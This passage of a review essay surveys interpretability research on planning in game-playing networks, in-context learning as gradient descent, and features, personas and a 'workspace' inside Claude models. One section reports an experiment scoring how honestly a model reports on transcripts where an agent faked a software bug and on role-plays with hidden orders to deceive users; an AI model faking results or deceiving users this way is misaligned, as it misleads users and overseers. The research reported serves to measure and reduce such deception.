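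Computer scientists would still call this search, because breadth-first search also finds the shortest path by extending all paths at the same rate, without comparing their lengths at the end. But water poured into a maze also tends to reach the exit by the shortest route first, and water doesn't represent an objective. The network's preference for short paths comes from timing. Its preference for paths that reach a target is closer to an explicit objective, because activations at the targets produce it.

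| Part of an optimiser | Found in the Sokoban network? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Yes | Partial paths in the path channels, sometimes two for the same box |
| Extension | Yes | Weights that continue a path, with longer paths when researchers scale them up |
| Evaluation | In part | Obstacles weaken a path, but no activation is known to score a path's length |
| Choice | Yes | The stronger path eliminates the weaker unless researchers cut the connections |

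Bush and colleagues treat evaluation as a condition for planning, but their evidence that the network evaluates routes consists of examples, such as a level where it replaces a blocked route with a longer one. Pruning blocked routes would also produce this behaviour. The network does have a separate output that estimates future reward, probably by counting active squares in the path channels, but it computes this estimate alongside the move and doesn't use it to choose the move.

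The network contains a planner in any ordinary sense of the word. Whether it contains an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense depends on whether the strength of a path counts as a score on an explicit objective. The 2025 paper describes a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, so its claim is easier to support.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

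Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with an ordinary search algorithm. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search algorithm. The network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares as a language model processes words. It chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers, so any look-ahead must happen inside that pass.

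In one of the puzzles used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers tested this on 22,500 puzzles by patching in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. They chose alterations that changed this network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly give the same result on both boards.

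In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%. A probe could also predict the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

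One attention head copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", which is a metaphor, because both squares are on the board at once. The head copies between them as a head in a language model copies between two words. The copying does affect the network's output, since setting that single attention value to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

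These experiments show less than the Sokoban ones about how the network computes its plans. Other heads, which attend along the paths of knights, bishops or rooks, seem to help work out what a piece could do after the third move, so they may be part of how the network extends a plan. But Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares different lines. They also found no comparable effect for the square of the opponent's reply, and could only guess why.

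In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work to longer sequences and found weaker effects from the fifth and seventh moves. He also tested 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if both lines affect the choice. Cruz says he can't determine whether the network truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The head that copies information from later moves responds to particular arrangements of destination squares, such as a capture on the square where a piece has just landed. The patching results are consistent with this being either one step of a general algorithm or a very useful pattern.

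### When the network finds the move but doesn't play it

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the same chess network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, many of them ending in checkmate, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found also appeared in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.

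Most of the right moves involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues think the late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. They changed the activations near the end of the network so that its choices depended less on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

This shows that a preference for safety can keep the network from playing the right move, but it is weaker evidence that the change only uncovered an answer the network had already found. On a more general set of puzzles, the network with the same change also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Bold moves are often right in chess puzzles, so a change that favours them should improve results whether or not the network had already found the solution.

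A further result counts against calling the whole network an optimiser. The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. A literal optimiser would choose the move with the higher estimate. This network contains both look-ahead and a way of evaluating positions, but in most of these puzzles it chose a move with a lower estimate than the right one.

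### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a transformer does this by running gradient descent, the method normally used to train networks, within its activations. If so, the network contains an optimiser that searches possible rules for the task to find one that fits the examples.

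Suppose the examples are the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question is what goes with 3. The rule is to multiply by some number w. Gradient descent starts with w = 0 and repeatedly makes this change, where N is the number of examples and η sets the size of the step:

```
w ← w − (η/N) × Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ
```

With η = 0.2, the first step changes w to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the answer for 3 is 3. The next two steps change w to 1.5 and then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2.

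An attention layer can make the same calculation if it leaves out the step that turns scores into shares. Each position stores an x and a y, with 0 as the y of the question. The score between two positions is the product of their x values. The layer multiplies each example's −y by that score, adds up the results, multiplies the total by η/N and adds it to the y stored at the receiving position. For the question, this comes to 0.1 × (−2 × 3 − 4 × 6) = −3, which is the answer after one step with its sign reversed. The examples' own y values shrink to the part that w doesn't yet explain, so the next layer can repeat the calculation:

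| After layer | y stored for (1, 2) | y stored for (2, 4) | y stored for the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

No component stores w. The layers nevertheless produce exactly the answers that gradient descent would, provided that every position reads only from the examples.

This construction proves that a transformer *can* run gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small attention-only transformers on simple regression problems, and report strong evidence that training arrives at the same solution. They say deeper ones use an accelerated version.

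Other researchers interpret such networks differently. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) argues for a version of gradient descent that rescales the steps. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead for a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error. Newton's method, the classic example, would reach w = 2 in one step here. All these methods approach the same answer, so researchers can't tell them apart by the final output, but they might be able to by the answers available after each layer.

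### Do language models do this too?

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that the small transformers reveal little about real language models. The small transformers were trained only on sequences of examples followed by a question, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. The weights constructed to perform gradient descent also depend on the number of examples, which varies between prompts. And GPT-J, a language model, kept roughly the same ability to learn from examples while its weights changed steadily during part of its training, so one special setting of the weights can't be the whole explanation.

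They also point out that over 99.99% of the entries in two of the constructed matrices would be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, while LLaMA-7B's actual weights are much less sparse. This objection is weaker than it looks, because if we rotate the activations, the same calculation uses matrices with few or no zeros. There is no reason to expect training to produce the arrangement that is easiest to write down.

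Shen and colleagues have a better argument, based on the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Language models give different answers when the order changes, so they can't be doing exactly this. Some variants of gradient descent do depend on order, so Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with two common variants in LLaMA-7B. They found that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to order and change the model's outputs in different ways. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. "This transformer runs gradient descent" may therefore be literally true of some small networks trained on regression, but for language models it is at most a suggestive comparison.

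### What would make a planner an agent?

Finding a planning algorithm in a network supports a program-like description, because this identifies variables, such as the squares on a path, and the steps that change them. Planning alone is not enough to support an agent-like description. A navigation system, for example, plans a route to any destination the driver enters, but has no goal of getting there.

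The plans must also control what the system does, which is largely true of the Sokoban network but true of the chess network only in some positions. The system also needs an objective that stays the same in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might plan routes to doors or to red things, and its behaviour in training would look the same either way. Researchers could find out which by testing it with blue doors or by finding the objective that its planner uses to score routes. Hubinger and colleagues say they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, so even finding a complete planner wouldn't establish that a network has one.

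Kenton and colleagues' test also requires that an agent would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Bush and colleagues found that the Sokoban network forms new plans when walls appear or disappear during a level, but adapting to a new rule would be harder than adapting to a new layout. If an experimenter reversed the controls so that "left" moved the player right, the frozen network would presumably keep making plans that no longer work, because the weights that extend paths have the old effects of each move built in. Its memory might allow it to correct itself within a level, but the experiments described here don't test that.

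Even if the network qualified as an agent, the agent would be the whole network, not one of its parts. Hubinger and colleagues warn that "mesa-optimizer" doesn't mean a subagent inside the network. A path channel stores directions for the boxes, and the weights between channels extend those directions, but neither the channel nor the weights have a goal of their own.

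## Large language models: features described as plans, personas and a workspace

Researchers can look for a chess network's future moves at the squares where the pieces would land. A language model has no board, and its activations may concern anything people write about, so researchers must first extract features from the activations and work out what each one represents. Recent papers describe some of these features as plans, personas or the contents of a workspace, words people normally use about minds.

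### Extracting and labelling features

Polysemantic units are hard to label. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, through a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. It replaces the layers' units with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.

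The transcoder learns its features without labels. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and label it, for example as "Texas". In the philosophers' terms, the feature is a vehicle and the label is a claim about its content. Anyone with access to the network can measure the feature, but several labels usually fit the same measurements.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers narrowed down what one feature represented in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and for pictures of it. A feature for famous landmarks would also respond this way, so the researchers checked that this one activated most strongly only for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the feature, the model brought every conversation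 back to the bridge, including one about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

With millions of features, researchers can't examine each one so closely, and they often have a language model write the labels. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reviews ways of testing these labels. In the most widely used test, a language model receives only the label and a piece of text, and predicts how active the component will be on each word. When researchers first tried this on all 307,200 units of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 labels (0.3%) scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect score. Some labels probably scored low because their units are polysemantic, and no short label can fit such a unit. A high score may also depend partly on the skill of the model making the predictions.

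A label can correctly predict when a feature is active but be wrong about the feature's effects. Suppose a feature is active whenever a text mentions France. Amplifying it might make the model write about France, switch to French or do nothing noticeable, and the label "France" fits only the first result well. Researchers test labels against effects less often than against activations, and Feldhus and Kopf see a growing demand for tests of effects.

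### Graphs of a substitute model

To study how features work together, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, a method from their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Each graph covers a single prompt, with points for the active features and lines for their direct effects on later features and on the scores of possible next words. The researchers deleted the points and lines that mattered little, then grouped similar features by hand.

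The graph describes a replacement model, in which the transcoder's features replace the feed-forward layers. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes two versions. A full replacement model uses only the transcoder's outputs, so its errors build up from layer to layer. A local one adds a correction for each prompt to cancel these errors. If a layer's output is 10 and the features produce 7, the correction is 3. The local version therefore gives the same answer as the original model on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the correction, and a large one means the graph leaves much of the computation unexplained.

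The replacement model also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. When a prompt asked for the opposite of "small", one crucial step seems to have worked by changing where attention heads attended, which the graph could not show.

Even a replacement that gives the right answer may compute it differently. Suppose one layer turns x into x + 1 and the next layer doubles the result, so that 3 becomes 4 and then 8. Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to later layers, so a feature that reads x could learn to produce 2x + 2 in one step. The output would still be 8, but the graph would show one step where the model takes two. Lindsey and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which a chain of effects in the graph doesn't exist in the model.

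For this reason, the researchers treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on Claude itself. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that Claude uses an intermediate step, especially since the researchers had settled on the feature labels before measuring the effects.

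In these tests, the researchers hold activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer have to match the graph and are not evidence for it. They therefore rely most on changes in what the model writes. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, so they are evidence that a mechanism occurs but not that it is typical.

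### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model produces one word at a time, the graph showed that possible rhymes were active before it wrote any of the second line, not only when it reached the end. At the line break, features for the rhyming sound had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the graph traced the final "rabbit" back to that point.

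The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude and added "green". This changed the likely last word, but only when they did it at the line break and not at later words. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line to words that could lead up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

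Lindsey and colleagues call this planning. The word fits in one respect, because a representation of the last word affects the words before it. There is good evidence of candidates, one of the four parts of an optimiser that researchers looked for in the Sokoban network, but much less evidence of how the model evaluates them. In the published samples, a line after "The silver moon casts its gentle light" ends in "a lone white rabbit", which doesn't rhyme, and nothing later in the computation rejected that last word. The injection was strong, so it may have overridden a check that normally works.

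The label "planned word" also combines the feature's content with its role. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, including misspellings, where nobody would say the model is planning. It counts as part of a plan only when it is active at the line break and later computation depends on that activity. One of the published lines with "rabbit" injected ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the injected features carry information about the animal as well as the word.

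Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned.

### An addition circuit and the model's account of it

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel calculations. One gives an estimate near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the two calculations give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

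When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. Claude's account is right that 6 and 9 are added separately, but the graph shows an approximate sum instead of carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add because training rewarded right answers. Nothing in training forced its explanations to match its method. It would be a mistake to call the model's account a lie, because lying would require it to represent its real method and describe another, and the simpler explanation doesn't require that.

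Researchers also tested the label of the feature for 6 and 9 in a very different context from the one where they found it. The feature was active in an academic reference, with no plus sign, just before the year. The journal's volume number was 36, and volume 1 had appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the labels imply. This tested one step of the calculation in Claude itself.

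A feature's effect can depend on the context. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", which would be wrong. Other features, which respond to the form of the expression, use the 9 to compute 27. The description "these features make the model answer 9" would be fair for a simpler sum, but not for this one.

### A workspace for words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers took a different approach. They looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to use a particular word, now or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer, and averages the result over 1,000 texts:

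```
J = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at this layer)
word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × activations))
```

W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into word scores, and "norm" rescales the activations first.

Averaging across texts separates an activation's general tendency to raise a word's score from its effect in one context. Suppose that increasing an activation raises the score of "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three texts. The average is 2, so the lens associates the activation with "spider". If the same increase changes the score of "eight" by 6, −3 and −3, the average is 0, so the lens doesn't show "eight" despite the large effect in the first text.

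Gurnee and colleagues usually find about 25 such directions active at once in the middle layers. They call combinations of these directions the J-space. The directions account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations but have a disproportionate effect on what the model does. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed to 6.

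They repeated this kind of swap on 50 two-step questions, and the answer changed as intended in 70% of cases. To find out whether the J-space is special, they also built representations of the intermediate step without using the lens, then divided each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside was much smaller, but swapping it mattered more:

| What the researchers swapped, on 90 two-step questions | Answer changed as intended |
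|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the outside part works mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

The method gives more evidence of planned rhymes, this time in a newer model and without a transcoder. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens already showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word again affected the word before it.

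The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a space that all of them can read. This space can hold only a little information at a time. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function, though only in roughly the middle half of the layers.

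Some of their evidence follows from how they defined the lens. Its directions are the ones that affect what the model says, so changing them was likely to change the model's reports, as the researchers acknowledge. Their evidence about which tasks don't need the J-space is more impressive. They gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

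Removing the ten strongest directions at each position had a similarly selective effect. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text or extract an answer from a passage, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when the researchers removed the directions across enough layers. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped less if it wrote out its working, perhaps because its written text then contained the intermediate results.

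The evidence that many processes can read the same representation is weaker. The researchers swapped one country, animal, month or number for another across 16 kinds of question, for example France for China in questions about the capital, language and continent. The swap worked in only 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. Number swaps succeeded least often, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens finds the wrong directions for them.

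The comparison with the brain is also incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processes that compete to enter the space, and information passes through the layers once for each word instead of circulating. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, wrote an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). They mention that the report changed partly in response to their questions, so the comparison received some expert criticism before publication.

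Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. When they removed the strongest J-space directions, Claude described both its own "stream of consciousness" and other people's feelings, such as those of someone waiting for dreaded news, in a flat, mechanical style. The J-space therefore affects how the model writes about experience in general, though people could easily misread the flat self-description as evidence about whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces part of the work on an open model, concludes that it does not show whether the model has subjective experience.

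### Personas

Other directions affect the manner of a model's answers rather than a single word. In 2025, OpenAI described "persona features" and Anthropic described "persona vectors". Both groups shifted a model's character by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting it. Anthropic's examples included flattery and a tendency to make things up. OpenAI studied models that had learned bad answers on one narrow subject and then behaved badly on many others, and linked the wider bad behavior to a feature for a toxic character.

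A persona, in the ordinary sense, is a lasting group of traits that belong together. If a direction only makes answers ruder, "tone" would be a better word. "Persona" fits better when one change affects behavior on many unrelated subjects, as in OpenAI's models. Even then, the direction may strengthen or weaken the persona without encoding its traits.

Gurnee and colleagues report a related result with a clearer measurement. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They never trained it on how to finish the tasks. They then tested it, without any interruption, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. The model had to write a progress report, which a second model scored from 0 (admits the fake) to 1 (presents it as real). They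 also tested it on 100 role-plays whose instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, scored in a similar way. In each test, they repeated the measurement after removing the J-space directions for words such as "honestly" and "ethical":

| Average score (lower is more honest) | Faked bugs | Hidden orders |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Before training, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
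| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After training, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions undid most of the improvement and made no difference to the untrained model, which is strong evidence that the improvement depended on them. In the second, removing them made even the untrained model more deceptive, so part of the rise from 0.05 to 0.23 may not come from what the training added.

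The researchers also looked for signs of the model's usual character while it played others. When it took on one of 40 roles, from a poet to a demon, the lens often showed "disclaimer" and "fictional" at the start of its turn. Neither word ranked highly when the model played itself, or in the version of the model not yet trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model represents the role as a departure from its default character. This is plausible, but they only read the activations here. To show that the model uses this information, they would have to remove it and find that the role-play changed.

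The researchers told the model not to think about a topic while it copied a sentence. The topic appeared in the lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before the assistant training. The lens gives only a list of words, so a person has to infer how they are connected. The researchers' boldest interpretation, which they offer tentatively, is that "damn" shows the model registering its failure. But they acknowledge that the instruction alone might produce the word, whether or not the model fails.

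For the three words in this section's title, the evidence allows a range of readings:

| Word | Weakest reading | Strongest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Activations at a line break affect later words | In some poems, the model settles on a last word and writes the line towards it |
| Persona | Moving along one direction changes the tone of answers | One direction controls traits that appear together on many subjects |
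| Workspace | Directions linked to words also carry some intermediate results | A small shared set of representations serves many tasks, and mainly reports and reasoning in several steps depend on it |

### A society of voices

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) describe these texts as a society of voices that question and correct one another. A reader can check this description against the text, which may contain a proposed method, then an objection to it, then a passage that reconciles the two.

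Saying that each voice has its own component is a further claim. The same weights produce every word of a model's reasoning, just as one novelist can write both sides of an argument. Even if researchers found a feature that made the text more argumentative, and amplifying it improved the answers, that feature would be a cause of the conversation rather than one of the speakers. To identify a speaker, they would need to find a component that was active during one voice's passages and whose removal eliminated only that voice. Until then, describing the reasoning as a conversation between voices is close to literal for the text but figurative for the network.

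### Knowledge without a feature

All these methods look for explicit representations, which are parts of the network that stand for something. Dennett argued that a system can also represent things tacitly, through how it is disposed to behave. In his example, someone remarked that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was true and useful for predicting the program's play, but no line of the program contained that rule.

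The toy network for the distance between two numbers is an even simpler case. It gives the same result for 5 and 2 as for 2 and 5, so in a sense it has the knowledge that distance is the same in both directions. This fact follows from the weights of the two units together. No unit represents it, so a complete list of what each unit represents would leave it out.

Dennett also argued that some knowledge must be tacit, for much the same reason that an inner recogniser can't fully explain how a person recognises faces. A chess player who consults an inner picture of the board still has to work out which moves are legal, and an inner rulebook doesn't help, because something has to apply the rules. At some point, the system must do the right thing without looking anything up. Similarly, saying that a model recognises Arabic with a feature labelled "Arabic" leaves most of the recognition unexplained,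 because something has to activate the feature for the right texts.

Claude's addition may be a case of this. Its answer to 36 + 59 has the right tens digit, as if it had carried the 1, but the reported circuit contains no feature for carrying. The circuit instead combines an approximate sum with the last digit to produce the answer. Claude can state the carrying rule in words, but in this circuit it follows the rule at most tacitly.

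This is a serious objection to the hope of making a model safe by listing its features and checking each one for danger. A harmful disposition might not have a feature, in which case it wouldn't appear on the list. But the objection doesn't cast doubt on features that researchers have already found and tested. Researchers can also still investigate a tacit disposition by finding out which inputs bring it out and which weights it depends on.

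Labelling a component by the inputs that activate it can also miss what the component does. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter's value may have no connection with any particular input. Someone who labelled the counter by looking at texts that made its value high would probably find no pattern, even though it simply counts repetitions.

### Understanding and belief

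Beckmann and Queloz think that what researchers have found inside language models can justify saying that the models understand things, in a limited sense. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections". On their account, a model has conceptual understanding if one feature unites many descriptions of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It understands the state of the world if it connects such features into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a circuit that generates them, as the network for modular addition did.

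This view is attractive mainly because behaviour often can't settle the question. A model that memorised every sum in a test would give the same answers as one that learned to add. Looking inside the models can distinguish them, whereas asking them is unreliable, as Claude's account of its own addition shows. Philosophers who make a similar case about desires point out that we have far less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to their internals. Beckmann and Queloz add that what we find inside may be very unlike human understanding, because models often run several mechanisms for the same task in parallel.

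Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that internal evidence is too fragile to support such claims by itself. On one proposal they discuss, an internal state is a belief if it is mostly accurate, fits with the system's other beliefs, occurs across many subjects and guides what the system does. Researchers have looked for such states by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. One early probe worked on affirmative statements but failed on negated ones, so it was not detecting truth in general. Later probes did better, but a direction that separates true statements from false ones might still represent "widely believed" or "what experts say", since these nearly always give the same results as truth.

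Friedman and Duede's strongest argument is that belief resembles acceptance, a state the philosopher Michael Bratman described. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason and act on that basis, without believing it. Her acceptance could meet many of the conditions for belief. We tell the two apart by varying the situation. New evidence should change a belief, but a change in the stakes should not. Acceptance does depend on the stakes, so the lawyer might drop it when a friend asks whether to lend the client money. A probe trained on a fixed list of sentences cannot reveal this difference.

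They raise the same problem for intentions, using the rhyme circuit as an example. An intention normally involves commitment, meaning that it is fairly stable, fits with other intentions and ends deliberation. A planned rhyme meets part of what an intention requires, since it concerns something that hasn't happened yet. But the poem experiments don't test whether the model would keep to "rabbit" if the middle of the line gave it a good reason to change.

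This objection is persuasive for belief and intention, which we define partly by how they respond to changing circumstances, but less so for the modest kinds of understanding that Beckmann and Queloz describe. For example, a network could add by rotation or by looking up memorised sums. The difference is internal, and observing more of the network's behaviour may not show which method it uses.

The two sides also disagree less about method than their conclusions suggest. Beckmann and Queloz count a feature as genuine partly because amplifying it changes what the model writes, which is behavioural evidence. Friedman and Duede want to combine internal methods with tests across many situations. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with Spanish passages is a small example of this combination. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model was naming the language or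 merely continuing the text, and the researchers had to change both the task and the activations to tell where the model used it.
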